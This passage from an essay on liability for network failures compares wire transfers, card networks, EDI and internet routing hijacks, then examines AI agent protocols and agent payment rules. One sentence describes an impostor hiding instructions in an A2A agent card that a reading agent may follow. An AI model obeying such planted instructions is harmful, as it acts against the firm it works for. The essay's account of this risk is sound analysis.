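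PCCW could have prevented the diversion most cheaply. It knew who its customer was, and a filter accepting only the addresses Pakistan Telecom was entitled to announce would have stopped the false route at the first step. But such a filter mainly protects strangers. Suppose it costs a carrier $200 a year to maintain the filter for one customer, and without it there is a 1% chance each year of a mistake that costs other people $100,000. The expected loss is $1,000 a year, more than the filter costs, so under Learned Hand's formula the carrier is careless not to filter. If nobody can make the carrier pay for the loss, it still saves $200 a year by not filtering.

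The third case was deliberate. On April 24, 2018, attackers used a small Ohio provider's network to announce addresses belonging to Amazon's domain name service, which translates website names into addresses. For about two hours, some people who typed in the name of MyEtherWallet, a cryptocurrency site, reached a copy that the thieves ran. Their browsers warned them that the site's certificate was not genuine, but some clicked past the warning. The thieves took about $150,000 (Yoo and Wishnick 2019, *Lowering Legal Barriers to RPKI Adoption*). The people who lost money had no dealings with the Ohio provider.

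### Why the victim usually keeps the loss

The victim of a diversion normally has a contract only with its own provider. Large networks often exchange traffic with each other without a written contract. Packet Clearing House, a non-profit that supports internet exchanges, surveyed nearly two million traffic-exchange agreements in 2016 and found that 99.9% were handshake agreements.

Companies that pay a carrier for a connection do have a contract, but its terms are usually no help. Carriers typically refund part of the monthly fee for an outage and exclude consequential damages. A company that pays $3,000 a month and loses its connection for two hours might get back

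$3,000 × 2/720 ≈ $8.

The remaining claim is negligence, but courts are reluctant to award damages for purely financial loss. Yoo and Wishnick studied how such a claim might fare against a registry that publishes faulty routing data. They expected that claimants would also struggle to prove what caused the loss, and would have a weaker case if they had ignored good practice themselves. A claim against a careless network would probably face the same problems. Yoo and Wishnick knew of no American case over harm from faulty routing registry data or faulty website certificates, though they noted that parties may have settled privately.

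The culprit may also be abroad or impossible to identify. Bangladesh Bank knows which Manila bank received its stolen money but has still spent more than seven years trying to recover it in American courts. The victim of a hijack often knows much less, because an attacker can put another network's number in the routing announcement.

The losses can also be hard to measure. YouTube's lost advertising revenue is difficult to estimate because a person who cannot watch a video at seven may watch it at nine. Even when the total is clear, each victim's loss may be tiny. In November 2026 an attacker redirected the work of Bitcoin miners connected to Braiins, a company that pools their computing power. According to EconoTimes' *Braiins Says BGP Campaign Affected More Than 1,000 Mining Sites* (2026), each European episode affected 1,050 to 1,600 sites, and the diverted rewards stayed below $17,000.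 That is less than $17 per site. The episodes lasted between 6 and 49 minutes, CoinLab's *Braiins* (2026) reports. The attacker broke into neither the pool nor the miners' own equipment, according to Braiins' *SECURITY ALERT*, so a miner who wanted compensation would have had to sue whoever let the false route through.

Regulators do penalise some routing failures. In November 2023, key routers at the Australian carrier Optus disconnected themselves in response to a flood of routing updates from outside the network, and more than 10 million customers lost service. Optus later paid over A$12 million because more than 2,000 people could not reach the emergency number. In the United States, T-Mobile paid $19.5 million over a 12-hour outage in June 2020 that began with a failed link and grew because of a routing mistake. Thousands of emergency calls failed during that outage.

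Those penalties were for breaking emergency call rules and went to the government. In each case the regulator penalised a carrier that had failed its own customers, so the penalties give a network no reason to protect another network's customers. Some deliberate hijackers can be prosecuted. In 2022 three current or former executives of the advertising firm Adconion Direct pleaded guilty to misdemeanours in San Diego, after prosecutors accused them of sending spam from hijacked address blocks. A conviction can deter hijackers, but it does little to compensate an online shop that was unreachable for an afternoon.

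### Filters, disconnection and shame

One way operators can punish each other is to disconnect. In July 2018 several carriers cut off Bitcanal, a Portuguese company, after an operator posted evidence of its hijacks to a mailing list. This took years of complaints, because each carrier could expect to lose a paying customer to a rival. Disconnecting a network also harms any innocent customers it has, so it is hardly a credible threat against a large carrier.

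Publicity works better against companies that care about their reputation. In June 2019 a Pennsylvania steel company leaked routes from one of its providers to the other, Verizon, which passed them on. Cloudflare, which delivers content for millions of websites, lost about 15% of its traffic at the worst point. The same day, it published a blunt account blaming Verizon for not filtering the routes. A criminal network has no reputation to lose, but exposure lets others block it. Spamhaus' *The NTT network that isn't NTT* traces a network that posed as the Japanese carrier NTT and hijacked unused addresses belonging to Siemens and others.

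The Internet Society, a non-profit that promotes an open internet, turned these habits into a written code in 2014, the Mutually Agreed Norms for Routing Security (MANRS). A network that joins promises to filter its own and its customers' announcements, block traffic with forged sender addresses, keep its contact details up to date, and publish which routes it means to announce. Joining is voluntary, so a carrier that never filters its customers' announcements can stay out. Unlike Visa's rules, the norms do not require members to compensate anyone.

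### Signed records

Filtering by hand requires an accurate list of who holds which addresses. Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI) supplies one that software can check. The holder of a block signs a record, called a route origin authorisation, that states which network may announce the block and the smallest piece of it that network may announce. Other networks download these records from the five regional address registries and compare each announcement with them. An announcement that matches a record is valid, while one that conflicts with the records for its block is invalid, and a careful network drops it. A network normally has to accept announcements that have no record, because nearly half of all routes still lack one.

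A company gains nothing from signing its records unless other networks check them, and a network gains little from checking unless companies have signed. Yoo and Wishnick call this a chicken-and-egg problem.

On May 1, 2025, at about 16:50 UTC, the large American provider Cox Communications began announcing thousands of extra routes, and more followed an hour later. Huston counted 4,651, of which 4,644 were invalid under Cox's own signed records. They seem to have been small pieces of Cox's own address blocks that should have stayed inside its network. Networks that drop invalid routes did not accept them. Huston saw them because his observation network deliberately accepts invalid routes to measure how many others filter. According to his tables, most of the routes lasted nearly five hours. He describes no victims or penalty, and asks why Cox did not run the same check on its outgoing announcements,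 which would have stopped the leak.

If enough networks had checked the same records in 2008, YouTube would probably have stayed online in most of the world. But the records can be used to verify only the last number in the path, which identifies the network where the route supposedly begins, so an attacker who copies that number can still pass the check.

On August 28, 2026, an attacker diverted traffic meant for Softaculous, which makes software for web hosting companies, according to Kentik's *Latest BGP Hijack Targets Hosting Software Vendor*. Softaculous's update server used addresses belonging to the German host Hetzner, which announces them as part of a /16, a block of 65,536 addresses. Hetzner's signed record allowed pieces as small as a /24. The attacker announced the /24 containing the update server and put Hetzner's network number at the end of the path, so the route counted as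 valid. The attacker then used the diverted traffic to obtain a working security certificate for Softaculous's domains, so customers didn't get the kind of warning that MyEtherWallet's users received in 2018, and sent some of them a malicious update.

A record that allowed only the /16 would have made the false /24 invalid. The attacker could still have announced the whole /16 under Hetzner's number, but that route would have had to compete with the real one for traffic. Hetzner may have had a decent reason for the looser record, since a network that wants to fight a hijack the way YouTube did has to be allowed to announce small blocks. Still, Hetzner could easily have used the stricter record, and its customer Softaculous and Softaculous's own customers were harmed because it didn't. Kentik thinks the route came from a network called NexonHost, either because someone had broken into it or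 because a customer had exploited gaps in its security. A plaintiff would therefore start without knowing for certain who was responsible.

Another attacker switched from false origins to false paths during a single campaign. BGPKIT's *A 2026 BGP Hijack Campaign Against Chinese ISPs* (2026) reconstructs four months of false routes for the addresses of China's three big carriers. In June, the announcements gave false origins for thirteen /24 blocks. From July 19, they listed the carriers' real network numbers at the end of an invented path, and one snapshot showed 1,294 China Mobile blocks affected. Checking the origin cannot catch this, because the listed origin is correct. Engineers are working on signed records for the rest of the path. Huston remarks that some people expect these soon, while others take the long delay as a sign of little interest.

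The Communications Sector Coordinating Council reported that signed records covered just over 50% of the world's routes in 2024. In October 2019, The Register (2019) counted around 2,000 of roughly 50,000 internet providers in the system. These figures measure different things, but adoption clearly grew. There is less evidence that harm fell too. Incident counts depend on how small an event the counter includes, and attackers blocked from using one method have moved to another.

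### The registry that feared being sued

ARIN, a private non-profit, is the registry for the United States, Canada and part of the Caribbean. To check North American routes, a network's software needs a small file from ARIN to find and verify the signed records. The other four registries let software makers build their files into the program, but ARIN made users fetch its file from its website under its *Resource Certification Relying Party Agreement*.

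That agreement required the user to indemnify ARIN against any third-party claim connected with the use of the data. Suppose ARIN's staff make an error that invalidates a hospital's routes. A carrier's routers correctly drop the routes, and the hospital sues ARIN. The carrier would have to pay ARIN's legal costs and any damages, even though ARIN made the mistake. Yoo and Wishnick object that a registry with this protection has less reason to be careful, which is the moral hazard that Anderson saw in British banks.

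Researchers spent a year interviewing people in the industry about the effects of the indemnity clause in ARIN's agreement. Many engineers could not accept an indemnity without an internal company review, which took time, and some said their legal departments found the clause too strict. Engineers therefore had to decide whether trying a free security measure was worth the trouble. Another study had found that 20% of the networks checking signed records left ARIN's out. Signing routes therefore gave American companies less protection, so they had less reason to do it.

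The evidence that ARIN's indemnity clause held back adoption is reasonable but not conclusive. ARIN's members had already accepted a similar indemnity when they registered their addresses, so few of them can have objected to it in principle. Yoo and Wishnick describe it as a contributing factor. AT&T, one of the largest American networks, began dropping invalid routes from its peers in February 2019, before ARIN had softened the clause. But coverage was well ahead in Europe, where the registry's terms disclaimed liability for damage. An indemnity seems to put people off more than a disclaimer does, because a disclaimer only takes away a claim they will probably never have.

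ARIN had reason to protect itself from lawsuits. Its annual budget was about $22 million, and a large negligence suit could have threatened the body that hands out internet addresses for most of a continent. Even a hopeless suit costs money to defend. Yoo and Wishnick thought ARIN could drop the agreement, keep the disclaimers without the indemnity, or move the service into a separate company that could fail without taking the registry down. They expected the disclaimers alone to defeat most claims by users.

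ARIN eased its terms in stages. Operators were complaining by 2014. In 2016 ARIN stopped requiring a click to accept the terms, and in 2018 it let software makers collect the acceptance during installation. ARIN (2019) announced a revised agreement on October 21, 2019. According to Yoo (2023), *Progress Report on Legal Barriers to RPKI Adoption*, the revised indemnity no longer covered claims arising from ARIN's gross negligence or wilful misconduct, and users could now share the data in machine-readable form, but not for network routing, which is the purpose of the data. ARIN removed most of that restriction in September 2022, when it also allowed software makers to include its file.

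Under the revised clause, users still bear the risk of ordinary careless mistakes by ARIN, and Yoo rated the problem only partly solved. He also reported that when ARIN switched off its service as a test, networks kept running on saved copies of the records for about 24 hours. If most outages are shorter than that, the disaster the indemnity guards against is not very likely.

Public bodies had particular trouble with ARIN's terms because the law often forbids them to promise an open-ended indemnity. ARIN would change the terms for them, but they had to know to ask. In *LESA* (2019), a mailing list discussion among research networks, Spurling describes having to argue with ARIN over the indemnity and arbitration clauses in its terms for signing routes, despite an existing agreement. These difficulties may partly explain why the federal government lagged so far behind. The FCC's *Reporting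 on Border Gateway Protocol Risk Mitigation Progress; Secure Internet Routing* (2024) reports that valid records covered less than 1% of traffic from federal networks, compared with 36% from other networks.

### Should the government require it?

In June 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American telecoms regulator, proposed that every broadband provider write a plan for signing its routes and checking other networks' routes, and update it each year. Nine of the largest, including AT&T, Comcast, Verizon and Cox, would have to file their plans confidentially and publish progress figures every quarter. The FCC suggested that a corporate officer should vouch for each plan. The proposal set no industry-wide technical requirements or deadlines, and it would not make networks compensate people whose traffic they had misdirected.

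The FCC argued that hijackers can expose personal data, steal money and spy for foreign governments, and that voluntary efforts had left large gaps. In May 2024 only 38% of American networks had signed records that others could check. All five commissioners approved the proposal, including Brendan Carr, who now chairs the commission (FCC, 2024).

The Internet Society had already opposed regulation in April, when a draft FCC ruling on another subject hinted at it. Morris and Polk (2024), in *The US FCC Signals a Dangerous New Course on BGP Security*, predicted that a mandate would slow progress while lawyers fought over it, burden small providers, and prompt other countries to impose conflicting rules. Communications Daily (2024) reported a complaint from USTelecom, a trade association, that the plans would let attorneys rather than engineers set security priorities. The government's telecoms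 advisers supported reporting rules if the FCC drew them narrowly.

The June proposal met part of the objection about small providers, since they would have to write a plan but not file it. The worry about lawyers has some force given the effect of ARIN's terms, though a duty to report is much lighter than an indemnity. The Cox leak partly supports both sides of the argument over whether voluntary effort was enough. Cox had signed records for 95% of its routes without any mandate, and those records limited the damage. But it had not checked its own outgoing announcements, and an officer who had to sign a plan might have asked why.

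The proposal has not advanced since. The FCC's *Unified Agenda of Federal Regulatory and Deregulatory Actions* (2026), published in August, lists it among long-term actions, with the next step undetermined. Its last dated entry for the proposal is from September 2024. The FCC had based the proposal mainly on its power over common carriers, and in January 2025 the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that broadband providers are not common carriers. In November 2025 the FCC withdrew a separate proposal on telecoms cybersecurity, which it now considered ineffective and based on faulty legal analysis.

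In May 2025, the Communications Sector Coordinating Council filed an industry guide with the FCC, with contributions from Cox and the Internet Society. The council advises organisations to list their addresses, rank them by the harm a hijack could do, and sign the most important ones first. It also acknowledges that many organisations outside the big network providers give routing a lower priority than threats they meet more often, such as ransomware and phishing.

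The EU's NIS2 directive, which member states had to apply from October 2024, requires telecoms networks, internet exchanges and many other services to manage security risks. They must also send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident and a fuller notice within 72 hours. The most important firms face maximum fines of at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A more detailed regulation requires cloud and domain name providers, among others, to follow best practice on routing security, but it does not cover ordinary telecoms carriers. The fines go to the state, so a Dutch shop that loses a day's sales because a carrier in another country passed on a false route still needs a basis in national law to claim for its loss.

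## How long did each settlement take, and why did the times differ?

American cardholders got a legal limit on their losses within five years of banks starting to accept each other's cards. Companies that sent money by wire didn't get one until 1991, and people who lose money to a diverted internet route still don't have one.

The table gives the four dates for each system. A rule counts as public only if it binds people who had signed no agreement. Intervals that are still open are measured to December 2026.

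| | Electronic data interchange | Interbank messages | Card networks | Internet routing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live operation | About 1975 | May 1977 | 1966 | Early 1990s |
| First notable failure | February 2024 | April 1973 | December 1966 | April 1997 |
| First private rule | 1990 | April 1979 | Unclear | None |
| First binding public rule | 1999 | January 1991 | January 1971 | None |
| **Operation to private rule** | About 15 years | 23 months | Unclear | About 35 years so far |
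| **Operation to public rule** | About 24 years | 13 years 8 months | 4 to 5 years | About 35 years so far |
| **Failure to public rule** | Rule came first | 17 years 8 months | About 4 years | 29 years 7 months so far |

### Dates that could move

The wait for cards was 12 years and 4 months if counted from Bank of America's Fresno mailing in September 1958. That count includes years with few losses to divide between strangers, because until 1966 the bank served both the cardholder and the merchant in each purchase. The federal limit also settles only what the cardholder owes. No general American statute divides the rest of the loss between the issuer and the merchant, and it is unclear when a card network first wrote a rule for that.

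The first interbank failure, in which Hyman-Michaels lost its ship over a telex, happened before SWIFT. Counting from the first cable transfers would make the settlement time more than a century, since banks were already paying each other by cable over a hundred years before *Electronic Funds Transfers* (1982), a report by UNCITRAL, the United Nations trade law commission. The 23-month figure may be slightly too long because it ends with SWIFT's April 1979 newsletter, which reprinted an earlier board paper.

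The table uses Article 4A as the first public rule for wires, though the 1979 *Delbrueck* ruling could also count. That ruling established when a CHIPS payment became final, only five years after Herstatt failed, but it concerned one clearinghouse and did not cover who pays for a late or lost transfer.

The dates for electronic data interchange (EDI) are the least certain. Companies had no reason to record their first live exchange, and they could settle early disputes quietly. 1999 is the year the Uniform Law Commission approved the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), which bound nobody until a state enacted it. UETA also covers only the two trading partners. When an intermediary such as Change Healthcare fails, courts still rely on contracts and general negligence law, about fifty years after companies started exchanging orders through EDI.

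### Why some networks wrote rules early

SWIFT could write a rule quickly because it chose its members, and a bank accepted the rulebook by joining. Swift says 518 institutions from 22 countries were on the network at its launch, and Scott and Zachariadis describe it as closed at the start in *Origins and development of SWIFT, 1973–2009*. By contrast, any two firms could exchange electronic orders, and almost any organisation could announce routes, so there was no point at which someone could ask every newcomer to sign a rulebook.

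Closed groups can run their own law for a very long time. Bernstein (2001), in *Private Commercial Law in the Cotton Industry*, describes one such system that has lasted since the mid-1800s. Most American cotton merchants and mills trade under privately drafted rules and take disputes to merchant tribunals, and the losers promptly obey the awards. Bernstein reports that the trade revises its rules when technology changes or a dispute exposes an ambiguity.

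SWIFT's 1979 rules had some of the same features, including arbitration among members who expected to deal with each other again. But while a bad cotton contract mostly hurts the people who signed it, a lost payment order can hurt a customer like Hyman-Michaels, which could not join the network and had no say in its rules.

Closed membership did not guarantee a useful rule either. CHIPS was also a members' clearinghouse, and it disclaimed all liability for delay. The effect of membership is hard to separate from the effect of an operator that can punish members, because SWIFT and the card networks had both, while EDI and internet routing had neither. The closest test is ARIN, the North American address registry. It has contracts with the organisations that hold its addresses, but it used its terms to protect itself and did not divide losses among the networks. An operator may need a reason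 to use its power for its members' benefit, and SWIFT had one because its members owned it.

Contracts that already link the parties help because a loss can be passed back through them to whoever should bear it. A chargeback, for example, goes from the issuer to the acquirer and then to the shop. But contracts also connected Hyman-Michaels to Swiss Bank through Continental Illinois, and Hyman-Michaels still recovered nothing. Most internet networks exchange traffic without a written contract, so the victim of a false route usually has no such chain of contracts.

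Another factor, which UNCITRAL pointed to and which fits all four systems well, is whether binding procedures already existed. SWIFT could make a bank pay for failing to follow a procedure only because it already had such procedures. For example, a receiving bank can be at fault for ignoring a gap in the message numbers only if messages are numbered. Similarly, a card network can check whether a terminal read the chip, and a buyer's software can detect that no acknowledgement has arrived. The internet's routing protocol does not require a carrier to filter its customers' routes, so a carrier that passes on a false one has broken no rule of the protocol.

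Even at SWIFT, liability extended only as far as the common procedures. A receiving bank was responsible if it missed the payment date, but that date was subject to national conventions, and SWIFT accepted that each bank had its own terms of business.

Networks also found it easier to allocate losses that they could calculate. Interest depends only on the sum, the rate and the number of days. According to UNCITRAL, claims for late interest were almost unknown in the early 1960s but were made daily by 1982, when rates were high and company treasurers had learned to watch their cash. Such frequent, simple claims gave networks good reason to write a rule for them.

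The networks had no rule for exchange losses, and Santa Lucia shows that courts disagreed on how to calculate them. The German bank lost a million marks because its dollars arrived late. A court that converts the loss at the rate on the day they arrived, three marks to the dollar, will award $333,333. If the dollar has fallen to two marks by the day of judgment, converting on that day gives $500,000. If it is worth one mark when the loser pays, converting then gives $1 million. American federal courts used either the date of the breach or the date of judgment, depending on where the debt arose, while the House of Lords had chosen the date of payment. SWIFT's interest rules would have identified the bank at fault but not the amount it owed.

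### Why legislatures moved at different speeds

The best evidence on public rules comes from American electronic payments, because Congress protected consumers long before the states protected businesses. Consumers' liability limits under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act took effect in February 1979. Businesses, which often used the same banks, waited almost twelve years longer for Article 4A. Tallackson and Vallejo describe the consumer statute as protecting people who make small payments and have little bargaining power, and consider it a poor model for commercial wires.

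Consumers are numerous, and a legislator can easily explain a $50 limit to them. Businesses that lose a wire transfer are few, and people who lose money to a false route may lose very little each, as the Bitcoin miners did. But organised victims do not always get what they want. For example, large retailers had organised before the card networks' chip rule, and it took effect anyway.

The *Evra* court case seems to have influenced the content of the law on wire transfers more than its timing. The drafters of Article 4A cited a brief from the case to explain their limit on damages, but the sponsors of the Uniform Commercial Code had begun work on electronic payments in 1977, four years before the trial judge awarded $2.1 million.

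A British case from the same period cost a customer even more. In *The Chikuma* (1981), a correspondent bank telexed instructions for a payment of $68,863 towards the hire of a ship but did not provide the money for another four days. The shipowner withdrew the ship, and the Norwegian company that had hired it reportedly lost more than $3 million. The Court of Appeal estimated that the bank had earned between $70 and $100 in interest. The House of Lords ruled that the payment was not complete in time, so the loss stayed with the customer. British banks therefore had less reason than American ones to want a statute limiting their liability.

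The EDI contracts came before any well-known lawsuit. In 1989 Boss and colleagues asked whether the law should be "active or reactive" when technology changes. If lawyers waited, they would mostly draft agreements for individual clients or litigate after something had gone wrong. Their American Bar Association committee chose to act early, and the model agreement followed a year later.

Yates and Murphy argue in *Political and Legal Responses to Cooperative Standard Setting* that governments often lacked the expertise or the will to set industrial standards. Governments instead encouraged private organisations to set them and later referred to the results in legislation.

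*Private Standards and Public Governance* (The Regulatory Review, 2019), a law professor's review of Yates and Murphy's history of standard setting, accepts that the need for coordination outpaces what governments can provide. But it finds much less evidence that private standards solve social problems. For example, companies that adopted a voluntary environmental standard reduced their toxic emissions only very slightly.

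This distinction helps explain why formats come before loss rules. Every participant gains when all use the same format, but a loss rule makes somebody pay. For example, a federal rule established the X12 format in American health care, but no rule determined who would pay if a clearinghouse went down.

Central banks were also slow to get involved in SWIFT. In March 1977, two months before the first message, a working party of central banks concluded that SWIFT would present no major problems for them for at least three years, Schenk found. The leading central banks negotiated formal oversight about twenty years after the launch, and they still rely mainly on persuasion. SWIFT's early private rule on interest may have contributed to the delay by dealing with the most frequent complaint.

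### First rules and lasting rules

The first liability rule does not always last. Article 4A's rule on lost wires has stood since 1991, but its rule on fraud has come under more pressure. That rule makes customers responsible for the payment orders they give, and fraudsters have learned to talk customers into giving them. Article 4A still leaves these losses with the payer, but Britain moved most of them to payment firms in October 2024, and the European Union agreed on a narrower change in November 2025.

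In October 2015, almost 45 years after the federal limit took effect, the card networks moved many counterfeit losses from issuers to shops without chip terminals.

A rule seems to last as long as the failures its drafters had in mind stay the same. A lost payment order is much the same problem as a lost telegram, but thieves can adapt to a fraud rule by looking for payments that nobody has a strong reason to stop. The first interval is therefore a reasonable measure of how long it took to settle who pays for delay, but a poor one for fraud. In the United States, the argument over tricked payers is still going on.

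### Did waiting do harm?

In 1982 UNCITRAL acknowledged that electronic transfers had developed in a "partial legal vacuum" but thought it premature to unify the law. Links between banks' computers were still new, and practice was changing so fast that new rules might be obsolete before they came into force. UNCITRAL proposed a guide to the legal problems instead.

Santa Lucia disagreed in 1988, arguing that the confusion would grow if each country wrote its own law. Many losses from late payments were also too small to justify a lawsuit, so courts could do little to discourage banks from holding money in transit to earn interest. Under uniform rules, everyone in the chain would have known what they might owe. UNCITRAL had already changed its mind in 1986, when it decided to start on model rules.

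Later events give some support to UNCITRAL's first view. The broad New Payments Code of the early 1980s failed, while the narrower Article 4A succeeded a few years later. Article 4A's rule on paying by account number alone is now dated, because it was written before software could cheaply check that the name matched.

Waiting also had drawbacks. UNCITRAL considered uncertainty about customers' rights the least satisfactory part of the situation. It quoted the general manager of a Danish tobacco company, who complained that slow and unpredictable transfers forced the company to allow a great deal of extra time for payments. The company could afford this nuisance, since sending $1 million five days early at 8% interest costs about $1,100.

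British cash machine customers gained the right to an immediate refund about thirty years after the United States limited customers' liability. This was too late for John Munden, who had to appeal to clear his name after disputing withdrawals.

Waiting seems to have done modest harm to companies that could protect themselves and serious harm to some individuals who could not. It leads to a better rule only if somebody uses the time to draft one. In internet routing, engineers have used the time to build signed records, but almost nobody has worked on compensation.

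### The limits of four cases

All four networks survived, which may make private rules look more successful than they usually are, because networks with intolerable rules could have disappeared early. The networks that failed might have had quite different loss rules. Schenk describes a rival to SWIFT that First National City Bank of New York introduced in 1975. The bank asked many of its correspondents to adopt its message format or end the relationship. SWIFT outlasted that system, but it is unclear whether liability terms had anything to do with it.

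There are more possible explanations than cases, and several of them occur together. SWIFT and the card networks had closed membership, a strong operator, contracts linking the parties and many losses that were easy to count. Internet routing had none of these. Comparing the four cases therefore cannot show which feature mattered most, or whether a network needs all of them.

There is also no control group. The closest substitute is to compare American consumers with American businesses, but they differ in the size of their payments and in what they can negotiate. American and British cash machine customers can also be compared, but they had different courts and regulators.

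The cases also influenced each other. The Uniform Law Commission helped sponsor Article 4A and then drafted UETA, and judges in wire transfer cases relied on decisions about telegrams. The dates are mostly American and show when a rule was published, which may be years after the banks or trading partners started to follow it.

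## Who pays today when AI agents of different firms fail?

By December 2026, the main protocol through which AI agents of different firms deal with each other was 20 months old, and its specification had no rule on losses. SWIFT's members had a written rule on late payments 23 months after their network carried its first message. General law treats an agent's act as the act of its deployer, the person or firm on whose behalf it acts, so a firm whose agent orders the wrong goods normally has to pay for them. The card networks apply their ordinary fraud rules when a thief is involved, but they have not settled who pays when an agent with permission to buy makes a mistake. An outsider who has no contract with anybody involved has to sue to recover a loss.

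### What the agent protocols settle

Suppose the hardware chain that orders heaters replaces its ordering program with an AI agent. The agent reads the chain's stock records through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic introduced in late 2024. Under MCP, a program called a server offers the agent tools, such as searching a database or booking a delivery. The chain's agent then asks the manufacturer's agent for 100 heaters through the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google launched in April 2025. Each agent that takes on work publishes an agent card, a short file describing what it can do and how to reach it, so agents can cooperate even if different companies built them.

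The Agentic AI Foundation now hosts both protocols. It is part of the Linux Foundation, a non-profit for open-source software. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026), more than 150 organisations support A2A, and firms already use it in supply chains and financial services. Tencent's WeChat is connecting to phone makers' assistants over A2A, so that users can ask an assistant to start a WeChat call.

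A firm can use A2A without joining an organisation or promising anything to other users. In that respect, A2A resembles electronic data interchange (EDI) more than SWIFT. Google released it under the Apache 2.0 licence, whose liability clause protects the software's contributors.

The chain's agent first has to know it has reached the real manufacturer. An impostor can copy the manufacturer's card and change only the address, or hide instructions in the card's text that the chain's agent may follow. The Agentic AI Foundation has therefore described an unsigned card as no more than a suggestion. Version 1.0 of A2A, from March 2026, supports signed cards, which let the reader check who issued them, but firms can still publish unsigned ones.

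The security rules of the Model Context Protocol (2026) require a server to check that an access token, the digital pass an agent presents, was meant for that server, so a pass for the stock database will not open the payroll system. However, a pass that lets an agent place orders does not show that the chain authorized an order for 1,000 heaters. The pass may also stay in use for a long time, and the Agentic AI Foundation notes that agents can keep working long after the user last dealt with them.

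Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), lawyers and engineers in Australia, make the same distinction in *Law at the Speed of AI*. They accept that the protocols can show that an agent exists and had technical permission to act, but say the protocols cannot show who is legally responsible for the agent or whether the person who granted the permission had any right to. The paper promotes their own registry for AI agents, so they have an interest in the gap being large. They still seem to be right on this point, since a clerk with a working login can also lack the authority to buy.

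The protocols do even less about records. *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (Kang and Diponegoro, 2026) checked the specifications of five agent protocols for six things that a group of agents would need in order to govern itself. Two of the six matter when something goes wrong: a log that nobody can quietly alter, and a rule for passing a decision up to a human. None of the five protocols had a rule for passing decisions up. On logs, A2A scored "absent" because its optional tracing feature only labels related messages. MCP scored "partial" because its sessions kept some state and its tools returned structured results.

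That score may now be too high. Kang and Diponegoro assessed the November 2025 version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), and the July 2026 revision has since moved to a "stateless" core, so a server no longer has to remember earlier exchanges. They also counted only what a specification itself contains, though a careful firm can keep excellent logs of its own.

If both firms keep records, a court can compare them, as it could with electronic data interchange (EDI). But the European model contract for EDI required each side to keep complete records for at least three years, and the Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol has no such requirement. A2A is designed for agents that cannot see each other's internal workings. This protects trade secrets, but after a bad order each side holds only part of the evidence, and neither knows why the other's agent acted as it did.

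### One purchase with a signed mandate

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an extension to MCP and A2A, goes further than either by producing signed evidence of what a buyer agreed to. The buyer signs a digital document called a mandate, usually with a fingerprint or something similar on their own device.

Suppose a shopper wants wireless headphones for under $200 and tells her agent to buy a pair when the price drops, even if she is asleep. The purchase would go roughly like this:

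1. The agent repeats back what it believes she wants: headphones, new, at most $200.
2. She approves these terms on a "trusted surface", a screen designed to show her exactly what she is signing. This creates a Checkout Mandate, which stays open while the agent looks for a match.
3. The agent finds a pair for $180. The merchant signs the cart, which commits it to supplying those goods at that price. If it doubts that they fit her request, it can insist that she come back and confirm.
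4. The agent closes the mandate. The merchant keeps it as evidence, while a separate Payment Mandate goes to her wallet provider and the merchant, and may go on to the card network and her bank.
5. Her bank, the issuer, approves the payment or asks her for further proof.

If she were present, she would see the finished cart and sign that instead. The first published version of AP2 used different names, calling the signed cart a Cart Mandate and the advance instructions an Intent Mandate. The Intent Mandate could also include an expiry time and the agent's restatement of the request.

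The records are useful in several disputes, but not in the one that agents are most likely to cause:

| What went wrong | What the signed records show | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|
| A thief set up the purchase | She never signed a mandate | Issuer or merchant, under the ordinary fraud rules |
| The merchant charged $240 | Her limit was $200, and the merchant had the mandate | Merchant, most likely |
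| The listing said "wireless" and the headphones have a cable | What the merchant undertook to supply | Merchant, as with any misdescribed goods |
| The agent misread an accurate listing, or left "wireless" out of its summary | She approved the summary, and the merchant supplied what was in the cart | Unsettled |

In the last case, all the signatures are genuine. The shopper approved terms that left out the one thing she cared about, and she probably didn't read them closely, because people use agents to avoid that work. The merchant did nothing wrong. The company that runs the agent made the mistake, but it has no part in the card payment and may have excluded liability in its terms of service.

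AP2 lists the user, the agent's developer, the merchant, the network and the payment processor as parties that might be to blame, but does not choose among them. It aims to provide "supporting evidence that helps payment networks establish accountability and liability principles". SWIFT's numbered messages came with a rule about who had to notice a missing number, whereas AP2 provides the evidence and leaves the rules on liability to others.

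Under the first version of AP2, the network and issuer would always learn that an agent was involved and whether the shopper was present. They could see more of the mandate at the time of payment if she consented and their contracts required it. In a later dispute, the merchant could send them the full mandate as evidence, as the network's rules allowed. This protects her privacy, but the issuer may approve the payment without knowing her instructions and then depend on the merchant to produce them. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports from a November banking conference that a bank may see what an agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorised.

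The main alternative to AP2 is the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP), which OpenAI and the payments company Stripe published in September 2025. (IBM had an unrelated protocol with the same initials, which merged into A2A.) ACP limits the damage by having the agent's platform pass on a payment token that works only for one merchant, up to a maximum amount and until a set time. The merchant remains the seller and handles refunds. A token capped at $200 stops an agent from spending $2,000, but it doesn't stop the agent from buying the wrong headphones for $180.

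### What the card networks have settled

Visa released its framework for agent payments on April 18, 2026, according to *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026). The software vendor TinyFish summarises the requirements as defined payment instructions, identity checks, the cardholder's acknowledgement of responsibility, and order confirmations kept for 120 days. The confirmations should therefore be available until the usual deadline for starting a fraud chargeback. The acknowledgement suggests that Visa expects cardholders to take responsibility for what their agents do within the instructions they are given.

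The dispute process isn't yet designed for these records. TinyFish found no reason code for agent purchases in Visa's or Mastercard's public dispute guides, and no field in the dispute file for the contents of a mandate. A merchant with perfect proof of what the shopper signed may still have to attach it to a claim under a category written for human buyers.

Mastercard's equivalent record, Verifiable Intent, links the cardholder's identity, the instructions given to the agent and the agent's dealings with the shop. Mastercard presents it as an audit trail for disputes. For companies, Mastercard launched Agent Pay for Machines in June 2026, which lets an organisation set spending limits that the software enforces. It also guarantees settlement, which protects the seller against not being paid but doesn't help a buyer whose agent kept within its limits and paid for the wrong thing.

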